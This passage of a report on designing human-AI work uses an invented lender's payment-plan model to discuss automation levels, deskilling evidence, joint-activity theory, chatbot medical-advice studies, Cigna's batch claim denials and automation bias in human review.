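Their other evidence came from industry. An American aviation report described several airlines that had written strict levels of automation into their policies. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations did not fit a single scale from low to high, and the airlines dropped the levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker said his technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation. He asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson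 and Skraaning also complained that the car industry's levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, although both intervene in the driving.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model, which he had helped create. He argued that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

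Jamieson and Skraaning argue convincingly that laboratory results should not be applied directly to expert work. Their case that the lumberjack effect is absent in expert work is weaker, because only one of the five experiments they compared, the one with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after the automation failed. A single null result, particularly from a small experiment, cannot settle the question.

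Levels are most useful to the lender as a precise way to record who does what. "A worker reviews refusals" could mean anything from level 2 to level 8, and a manager who has to pick a number must specify which. The number does not predict how well the arrangement will work. It also does not record what information the worker and the model need about each other, which concerns those who would replace levels with an analysis of interdependence.

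### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

The best recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly use such software perform differently without it.

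Their study used past records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software arrived. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers said in The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that most of them found fewer adenomas than before.

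Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, not proof. In a before-and-after comparison, the patients, the workload or the choice of which cases to do without AI may also have changed. The researchers were struck that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, but chance could produce the same pattern, since a centre that does unusually well in one period tends to do less well in the next.

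*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

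| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than at the start, though three doctors in each group found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

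The two studies can be compared roughly by their odds ratios, that is, the odds of finding a growth afterwards divided by the odds before. The Polish figures give

$$\frac{0.224/0.776}{0.284/0.716} \approx 0.73$$

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval includes a sizeable loss, but not quite one as large as in Poland. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

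Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which fades once doctors stop using the software. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it should not reassure the lender much, because its workers would use the model every day and do without it only during an outage or on an unusual case, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

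Doing worse without a tool also doesn't prove that people have lost a skill, as Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. They may do worse simply because the tool was useful. To show a loss, researchers need to compare them with similar people who never had the tool or who used it differently.

People can also adopt a model's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical trainees took advice from an AI system with a systematic bias. When the trainees later worked alone, they repeated the bias, although they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right. If the lender's model wrongly treated irregular earnings as a reason to refuse a plan, the lender's workers might keep doing so even after the lender corrected the model.

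Newcomers may lose more than experts from AI help, because they have not yet learned the skill. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, cite an experiment in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. On average, those who had AI help later understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults. Developers who engaged more actively with the AI's answers tended to learn more. But a carefully designed AI tutor produced large gains in a university physics course, so the effect of AI help depends heavily on whether the learner still has to do the reasoning.

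Trifonov and Levit propose that designers should divide up work with the aim of preserving people's skills as well as the quality of the work. For the lender, this might mean giving each worker a few ordinary requests a week to handle from start to finish without the model. Some customers would wait longer, but the workers would stay in practice and the lender would have a regular measure of how well they do alone.

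### Levels for AI agents

Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly describes a single decision. An AI agent may make dozens of decisions in one task, so some recent schemes describe the user's role over the whole task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed one with five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

| User's role | How the work proceeds | If the user is the lender's worker |
|---|---|---|
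| Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help | She runs the chat and asks the model for figures |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and either can take over | They share the chat, and she edits or takes over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge or preferences | The model runs the chat and asks her how to treat irregular earnings |
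| Approver | The agent works alone except when it needs consent, for example for a risky step | She sees only the refusals it wants to send |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or stop it | She reads the logs and has an off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability. A firm can keep a very capable model in a role where it must ask for approval, as the lender would by holding refusals for a worker. The scheme also makes a worker's job easier to picture than a number does. For instance, an approver who sees only refusals gets mostly hard cases, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge.

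The roles are harder to apply when a conversation involves two people. The lender's customer and its worker are both users, but their roles differ. If the model proposes a plan and waits for the customer's consent, she is an approver, even if no worker ever sees the case. The lender could then truthfully say that a human approves every plan. It could not say this of refusals, because the customer has nothing to approve and cannot stop the decision. The lender therefore has to state whose role it means and set the worker's level separately for each function.

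## Joint activity and the analysis of interdependence

The theory of joint activity grew out of research on how people hold ordinary conversations. Its central question is what the worker, the model and the customer need to know about one another.

### How two people come to understand each other

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says yes. He spoke the question at the start but did not succeed in asking it until she understood him.

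They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents a remark, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. The listener may have missed the remark entirely, noticed it without catching the words, caught the words without grasping the meaning, or understood it. The two move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. The remark then becomes part of their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and keep repairing as they talk.

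People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just waiting for complaints. In speech, this evidence includes nods, murmurs, eye contact and fitting replies. A chat window removes most of these signals. If the lender's model explains the charges in four paragraphs and the customer types "ok", her reply doesn't show whether she understood the explanation or even read it.

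Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to keep their combined effort low. It is often quicker to say something imprecise and let the other person help fix it than to compose a perfect sentence. A customer's first message is therefore often a draft. The lender's customer asked to move a payment date, and mentioned that her hours had been cut only after the model asked her a question.

### The two criteria and the Basic Compact

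Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this account from conversation to work such as surgery, aviation and relay racing. They count an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. By this standard, a model that fills in a form and a worker who later uses it to make a decision are not acting jointly either, because nothing the worker does affects the model's questions.

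The parties do not need a common goal. Drivers on a motorway coordinate even though they have different destinations. Similarly, the lender may want its money and the customer may want relief, but they can still work out a plan together if each compromises.

Joint activity depends on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes. Each party accepts that it may need to give up some short-term goals, and each tries to notice and repair any loss of common ground. The parties have to keep renewing the compact as they work.

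Klein and colleagues adapted an example from Cohen and Levesque in which two cars drive in a convoy. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going in the same direction, so he can follow her. This works only if she knows he is there, since otherwise she may drive too fast for him. Once she agrees, she slows down, stops weaving around other traffic and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. Either of them may leave the convoy but must tell the other.

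The arrangement is more likely to fail if a third person sets it up. Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow her, and Bob is not sure she agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If he takes a wrong turn, she may conclude he now knows the way.

At the lender, the model is in the friend's position. The worker needs facts from the customer, and the customer needs a decision from the worker, but the two may never speak directly. Each knows only what the model has passed on about the other's commitments.

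Klein and colleagues list three requirements for coordination: the parties have to be predictable to each other, have enough common ground and be able to redirect each other. The lender's customer should know when a decision will come and who will make it, and the worker should know what the model has already told the customer. The customer should be able to correct a figure before anyone relies on it, and the worker should be able to redirect the model from discussing plans to asking about the customer's health.

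### Which duties a model can keep

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact. They thought some future software might take part as a young child does, reading language too literally and missing nuance. Their example was a web service for driving directions, which could find the shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows of the area. A language model can now ask the traveller what she knows, so the example is out of date, and the general claim needs checking for each duty separately.

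Current models can perform several duties: acknowledging a message, restating what they take it to mean, saying what they will do next, warning the customer before they leave the conversation, and changing course when she corrects them. The lender can check most of this in transcripts. As in Microsoft's test, it should also compare any change the model reports with the account records, because a customer who believes a step is finished stops watching for it.

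Predictability is harder. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots programmed altitude limits for a landing and then had to enter a different runway. The software deleted the limits, which still applied, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed. Of the 14 who did, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A language model can keep track of an earlier instruction after receiving a later one, but its responses to small changes in wording can be just as surprising to the person relying on it.

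People also disagree about whether a model can notice that something is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that it cannot do so dependably, because developers train models to continue a given text, and this training does not account for what the text leaves out. This claim is too broad, since Microsoft's diagnostic system earned its score by asking for findings that nobody had mentioned. However, that system's task made it clear that information was missing. A customer's request for a new payment date gives much less reason to think that anything is missing.

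Meeting the duty to compromise on goals depends more on the lender than on the model, because a model can put the customer's long-term interest above this month's payment only if the lender has trained or instructed it to. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen add that a firm can use pay to align its employees' interests with its own, but that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on its training.

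Finally, some researchers doubt that a machine can intend to work with anyone. Klein and colleagues report the view of William Clancey, who reserved the word "collaboration" for beings conscious enough to have projects of their own and preferred to call software agents assistants. Klein and colleagues sympathised, but kept the language of teamwork because they thought it would help designers avoid unpleasant surprises. If Clancey is right, a model and a customer never strictly meet the first criterion for joint activity. The lender can set that question aside, because its customers need the duties performed and it can observe whether the model performs them.

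### How common ground fails

Klein and colleagues consider some loss of common ground inevitable and describe one recurring pattern. One person believes that another knows something. The other person does not know it and does not realize he should, so he never asks, and the first person takes his silence as confirmation.

In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a leaking fuel tank in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. He reasoned that a real leak would make the aircraft handle differently, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel.

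Everyone on that flight deck did his own job competently and answered honestly. Reporting back what one has understood can help, but Klein and colleagues doubt it helps much, because people mostly do this when they are already unsure. They think explaining the purpose of a request works better. If the captain had said he was trying to find out whether one wing was lighter, the first officer could have told him.

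### Coactive design, step by step

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a procedure for engineers, who had found words like "teamwork" too abstract to build from. The procedure begins with dependence, which arises when a party lacks something it needs to do an activity competently, such as knowledge, skill, time or energy. A dependence is hard if the work cannot succeed without help, and soft if help is optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. In Johnson and colleagues' experience, how a team handles soft dependences often separates great teams from good ones.

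The designer first breaks the task into parts and lists the capacities each part requires. Next she lists the possible arrangements, with each party in turn doing the work and the others supporting it. She then rates each party by colour, and the colours mean different things for the performer and for a supporter.

| Rating | The party doing the work | A party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
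| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the work fails |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

The designer uses the ratings to identify where support is necessary or worthwhile, then works out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct for each kind of support she decides to provide. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot built by Terrence Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help with that judgement, but only if she could see the obstacle, her answer changed what the robot did, and she could rely on the robot to ask before going ahead. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

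If nobody answered its question in time, Fong's robot decided for itself. That may be sensible for a robot facing a pile of rocks, but a lender that allows only people to refuse loans could not let its model refuse one because nobody had answered.

The last step is to look again at the whole system, because each remedy can create new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog has help finding the way, but now has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, giving the lender's worker the full transcript lets her see the conversation, but she then needs time to read it.

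### Three of the lender's functions

The table applies the method to three functions of the invented lender. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Function and what it requires | Who performs it | Who supports it | What they must see, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out circumstances: good questions and candid answers | Model (yellow) | Customer (orange), since only she has the facts; worker (yellow) | The worker sees the customer's own words. The customer knows who will read them. The worker can reopen a question. |
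| Notice distress: attention to wording and to what is missing | Model (yellow) | Worker (yellow) | The worker can see the conversation while it is going on, knows what will trigger an alert and can stop the model. |
| Refuse a payment plan: the facts, the policy and authority | Worker (orange), since she has authority but lacks the facts | Customer (orange); model (green), for sums and policy | The worker sees the answers behind each sum. The customer knows when to expect a decision and can correct a fact first. |

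In the row on distress, an analyst using the method rates both the worker and the model as unreliable, which the Fitts list did not allow, and considers whether they could catch more distressed customers together. That depends on whether they miss the same customers. If the worker misses 50% of distressed customers and the model misses 70%, and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss $0.5 \times 0.7 = 35\%$. If the model misses everyone the worker misses, adding it would not catch any more customers.

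The row on refusals shows a different risk. A plain list that assigns the questions to the model and the decision to the worker would look complete but miss this risk. Suppose the customer never mentions her credit card. When the model asks about other debts, she replies, "One or two, nothing I can't handle," and the model records no other debts of concern. The worker reads this, calculates that the customer can afford her normal payments and refuses a reduced plan.

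If the worker had asked the question herself, she might have heard the hesitation in that reply and asked how the customer was paying those debts. Working from the record, she has no reason to ask. The customer gets no further questions and assumes that somebody read and understood her answer, so each party believes that the other knows, as on the flight deck.

The remedy follows from the last column of the table. The worker needs to see the customer's sentence next to the model's interpretation of it, and to be able to ask the customer one more question before deciding. A list of assignments would not include these needs, because they don't change who does what.

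### Skill alone does not predict the result

Medicine offers the best evidence on how much gets lost in a conversation. Doctors have long used questions to get from what a patient first says to what the doctor needs to know. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between the two the preformulation gap. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted.

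Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when members of the public use a language model for medical advice (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

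Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
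|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, although the differences in conversation were within the margins of error.

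Information was lost in both directions. On average the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. Even if every correct final answer came from the model, participants kept a relevant condition in at most

$$\frac{0.345}{0.686} \approx 50\%$$

of the conversations in which the model had mentioned one. They had to pick it out, because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of these were correct. The lender's model could likewise describe the right plan among three and watch the customer choose another.

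Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. One deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

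Sometimes the model was at fault. Two participants described the same dangerous kind of headache in similar words, and GPT-4o gave them opposite advice. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), one wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room. It suggested that the other had a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark room. A patient has no way of knowing that the word "suddenly" matters so much, but a doctor would have asked how quickly the headache came on.

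The participants were acting, so they didn't have the worry or bodily sensations of a real patient, and it is hard to say which way this affected the results. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones do better on their own. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on a set of respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right urgency in 77.3% of its responses and an exact or acceptable one in 88.7%. It still underrated the urgency in 8% of its responses to high-risk cases, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1.

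That test involved no patients, so it measures the part of the task at which the older models were already good. Scores also depend on how researchers pose the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five recent models on the same 17 cases in different formats, and their overall accuracy was 63.6% in one and 70.1% in another. Newer models that ask more questions may well have narrowed the gap that Bean and colleagues found, but higher scores on complete case descriptions are not evidence of this.

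### When the customer also has to act

Some tests replace the person with another language model, which is cheaper and lets researchers run thousands of conversations. τ²-bench does this in its telecom support test, where both agent and customer can change the state of the service. This represents joint activity better than a test in which the customer only talks, because the agent has to get her to do something it cannot do for her. The lender has the same problem whenever a customer pays by standing order. The model can enter the new date in the lender's records, but only the customer can change the instruction at her own bank.

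Models now do well with simulated customers, and Sierra put the best text models at about 85%. Bean and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such scores. When they repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

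The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two to three points higher on average for the course of action. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated.

The simulated patients came from the same generation of models as the assistants, so better simulations may predict more. For now, the lender can use a test such as τ²-bench to identify a model that fails to guide even a cooperative customer. A high score doesn't show how the model would do with a customer who is ashamed of her debts and gives very short answers.

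### Does the theory tell engineers what to build?

De Winter and Dodou complain that the Fitts list's rivals are hard to refute and do not settle what to automate, and the same complaint applies here. Almost any conversation that went wrong can be explained afterwards as a loss of common ground, so the theory does little to help an engineer prevent the next failure.

Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. DARPA limited communication with the robot to encourage teams to make it autonomous. The researchers' team accepted the penalty for communicating more, and designed its system so that the robot and operator could work together.

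The team used the analysis to decide how the robot and its operator would share the hose task. The robot had to control its own footsteps, because a half-second delay prevented the operator from helping with balance. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not build software for that. The robot and the operator could each position the robot's hand, but neither did so reliably, so the team supported both.

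The team also tried automating the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back, but this kept failing. The robot could not verify its own grip, and the recording gave the operator no chance to check it. Letting her preview each step was not enough, because if she saw a mistake coming, she could only abort. The version that worked let her change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs, the team used 50 such scripts. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight failures.

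In those runs, the operator gave 99% of her commands to the robot's arms through a convenient on-screen model and the rest by setting individual joints. Without that 1%, the team would have failed three of the five runs. A manager at the lender looking at usage figures might well remove a feature that workers use once in a hundred cases, such as a button for telephoning the customer.

The team came first of 26 with a score of 52, against 39 for the runner-up. The two teams' robots each fell 12 times, so better balance probably does not explain the gap. However, this is only one team, it included the method's inventors, and it differed from its rivals in many other ways. The result shows that interdependence analysis can guide a successful design, but not that it works better than another method would.

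Johnson and colleagues also accept part of the objection. They write that the analysis identifies the available options but does not determine which to choose, and they describe the choice of mechanism as more art than science. Every kind of support takes time, so someone still has to decide which kinds are worth it. Klein and colleagues point out that nobody would run a 400-metre relay with 24 runners, because the handovers would take more time than the fresh runners saved.

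The economic model of chained steps gives a more definite answer by finding the cheapest way to group the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that this answer can change abruptly. Several improvements in AI may have little effect on a firm before one more makes it cheapest to reorganise the work into longer chains. But the model assumes that a person can verify the result at the end. The worker at the end of the lender's chain cannot tell from the tidy record in front of her that the customer hesitated.

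The interdependence table is easier to refute than the theory behind it because it is more specific. It implies that workers who see only the model's summary will wrongly refuse more customers than workers who also see the customer's own words and can ask her a question. The lender could test this by randomly assigning cases to the two arrangements. Medical researchers have begun to run similar experiments that vary how the conversation works. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) randomly assigned patients to either a structured agent or a minimally prompted chatbot to help them prepare for an appointment. If the lender found no difference in wrongful refusals, it could drop the extra support and give the workers' time to other customers.

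## When human review catches a model's errors

To oversee the lender's refusals meaningfully, a worker needs information, time, skill, authority and the freedom to disagree with the model without penalty.

| What the reviewer needs | At the lender | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The customer's own words, her account and a way to ask her a question | The worker can only check that the model's summary agrees with itself |
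| Time | Enough minutes to read the conversation | She reads the recommendation and skips the rest |
| Skill | Regular practice at judging plans herself | A fluent mistake looks right to her |
| Authority | The power to grant the plan | She spots the error, and the refusal goes out anyway |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets that allow for the time a reversal takes | She learns to approve doubtful cases |

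A shortage of any one of these can undo the others. Suppose the worker has the information she needs in 90% of wrongful refusals and recognises the error in 80% of those. She acts on only half the errors she recognises, because each reversal puts her behind on her daily target. She then corrects

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 36\%$$

of the wrongful refusals. Training that raised the 80% to 90% would bring this to only 40.5%. A fairer target, under which she acted on every error she recognised, would double it to 72%.

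Mitchell and colleagues also advise firms not to choose a reviewer who benefits from the approval. At the lender, that would exclude a worker whose bonus depends on how much of the arrears she collects.

### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna ran a review process that seems to have lacked most of these conditions. In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, who had persistent bone pain, was short of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

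Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare each test with the diagnoses that Cigna thought justified it. Claims that did not match went to a medical director. Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that fifty took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

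The company also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Signing denials in bulk removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna officials estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although the officials had acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

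Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would seldom hear about its mistakes. Van Terheyden, a doctor himself, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer judged it necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter cited the records, so access to the file was evidently not enough to correct the error.

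Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It described PxDx as simple software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures without using algorithms or AI. It said that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's statement that a physician reviews each mismatch individually and receives at most 50 at a time.

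Most of this reply concerns how much harm the denials did. The claim of individual review addresses the main accusation, but it is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little, because a doctor can approve a lookup table's output as carelessly as a language model's. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the chair of a congressional committee took the high rate of successful appeals as a sign that patients were paying bills Cigna should have covered. But patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower.

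Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they used the software. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

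Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx and dismissed every plaintiff's direct claim for unpaid benefits. Courthouse News reported that the claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the patients' interest) went forward. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

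### How to spend limited review time

Reviewers can also run short of time through ordinary staffing. In another invented example, a model makes 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 40 are wrong. Five reviewers each have six hours, which gives them

$$\frac{5 \times 6 \times 60}{1000} = 1.8 \text{ minutes per case}$$

Suppose a glance of this length catches 20% of errors, while a careful six-minute review catches 80%. The reviewers have time for 300 careful reviews a day.

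| Scheme | Errors in the reviewed cases | Errors caught | Cases the model performs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 1,000 cases | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Review 300 random cases carefully | 12 | 9.6 | 700 |
| Review the 300 riskiest cases carefully | 30 | 24 | 700 |

If reviewers glance at every case, the firm can say that a person reviews them all, but they catch only eight of the 40 errors. Careful review of the 300 riskiest cases catches 24, provided the firm can identify those cases. If the 300 it selected contained only ten errors, careful review would catch eight, the same number as glancing at every case.

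The lender could instead hire 17 reviewers and examine every case carefully, catching 32 errors. Each additional error caught, compared with reviewing only the riskiest 300 cases, would take about nine hours of extra staff time. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal cost the customer £1,500, far more than nine hours of a worker's time. But the customer bears that loss and the lender pays the wages, so the lender may not hire the extra reviewers.

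Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Swedish researchers tested using AI software to decide which examinations should get two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones, all with the software's support. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in January 2026.

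*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists working with AI software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readings. Their reading workload fell by 44%. Dropping the second reading for every examination would have cut it by 50%, so roughly one examination in eight still got two. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, 6.7 percentage points more than screening without it. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant. False alarms did not rise noticeably, and Sánchez gives the rate among the first 80,033 participants as 1.5% in both groups.

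The Swedish software affected how many radiologists looked at an examination, but at least one always did. The lender's 700 low-risk cases would get no human review, which the trial did not test. Skipping review may be acceptable for changes of payment date. If the lender lets only people refuse requests, it would have to put every refusal in the reviewed group, even those with a low risk score.

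A second screening study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, describes software that scored the cancer risk in 13,896 past examinations from 1 to 10. About 16% of the examinations got the top score, and these included 80% of the cancers. The software did best on cancers that radiologists were already catching. It gave the top score to 93% of those found at screening but only 40% of those diagnosed between screenings, some of which may have grown after the examination.

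The lender has a harder problem because it needs to find the cases its own model gets wrong. A model that takes "One or two, nothing I can't handle" to mean that a customer has no serious debts will probably rate her case as low-risk for the same reason.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a model's errors even when they have plenty of time and all the evidence. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify 60 pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, which they could judge from the pictures alone. About half the students also saw labels from a supposed AI system, which was wrong on ten of the samples. On those ten, students with the labels averaged 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for students without them.

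A model's errors can mislead experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Improving a model may therefore make human review of its work worse.

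The same problem arises in identity verification. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI system was right about 93% of the time. In the first experiment, with 94 participants, people did better overall with the AI than without it, but when it was wrong, they did worse than they did unaided. Telling them that the system was 70% accurate instead of 95% made no significant difference to their results.

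As a group, the participants in that experiment were never more accurate than the AI system. Many individuals were, including 30 of the 94 when they worked without it, so the choice of reviewer matters. Kokje and colleagues also tried showing a similarity score next to the AI's verdict. This raised average accuracy by about 1% because people did better when the verdict was right, but it didn't help them reject wrong verdicts.

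Instructions may not help much either. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann, who told some participants to ignore the AI's answers. Those participants were still more accurate when the AI was correct, so they had evidently used its answers. After a round in which the AI was always right, people relied on it more and made more errors when it was wrong.

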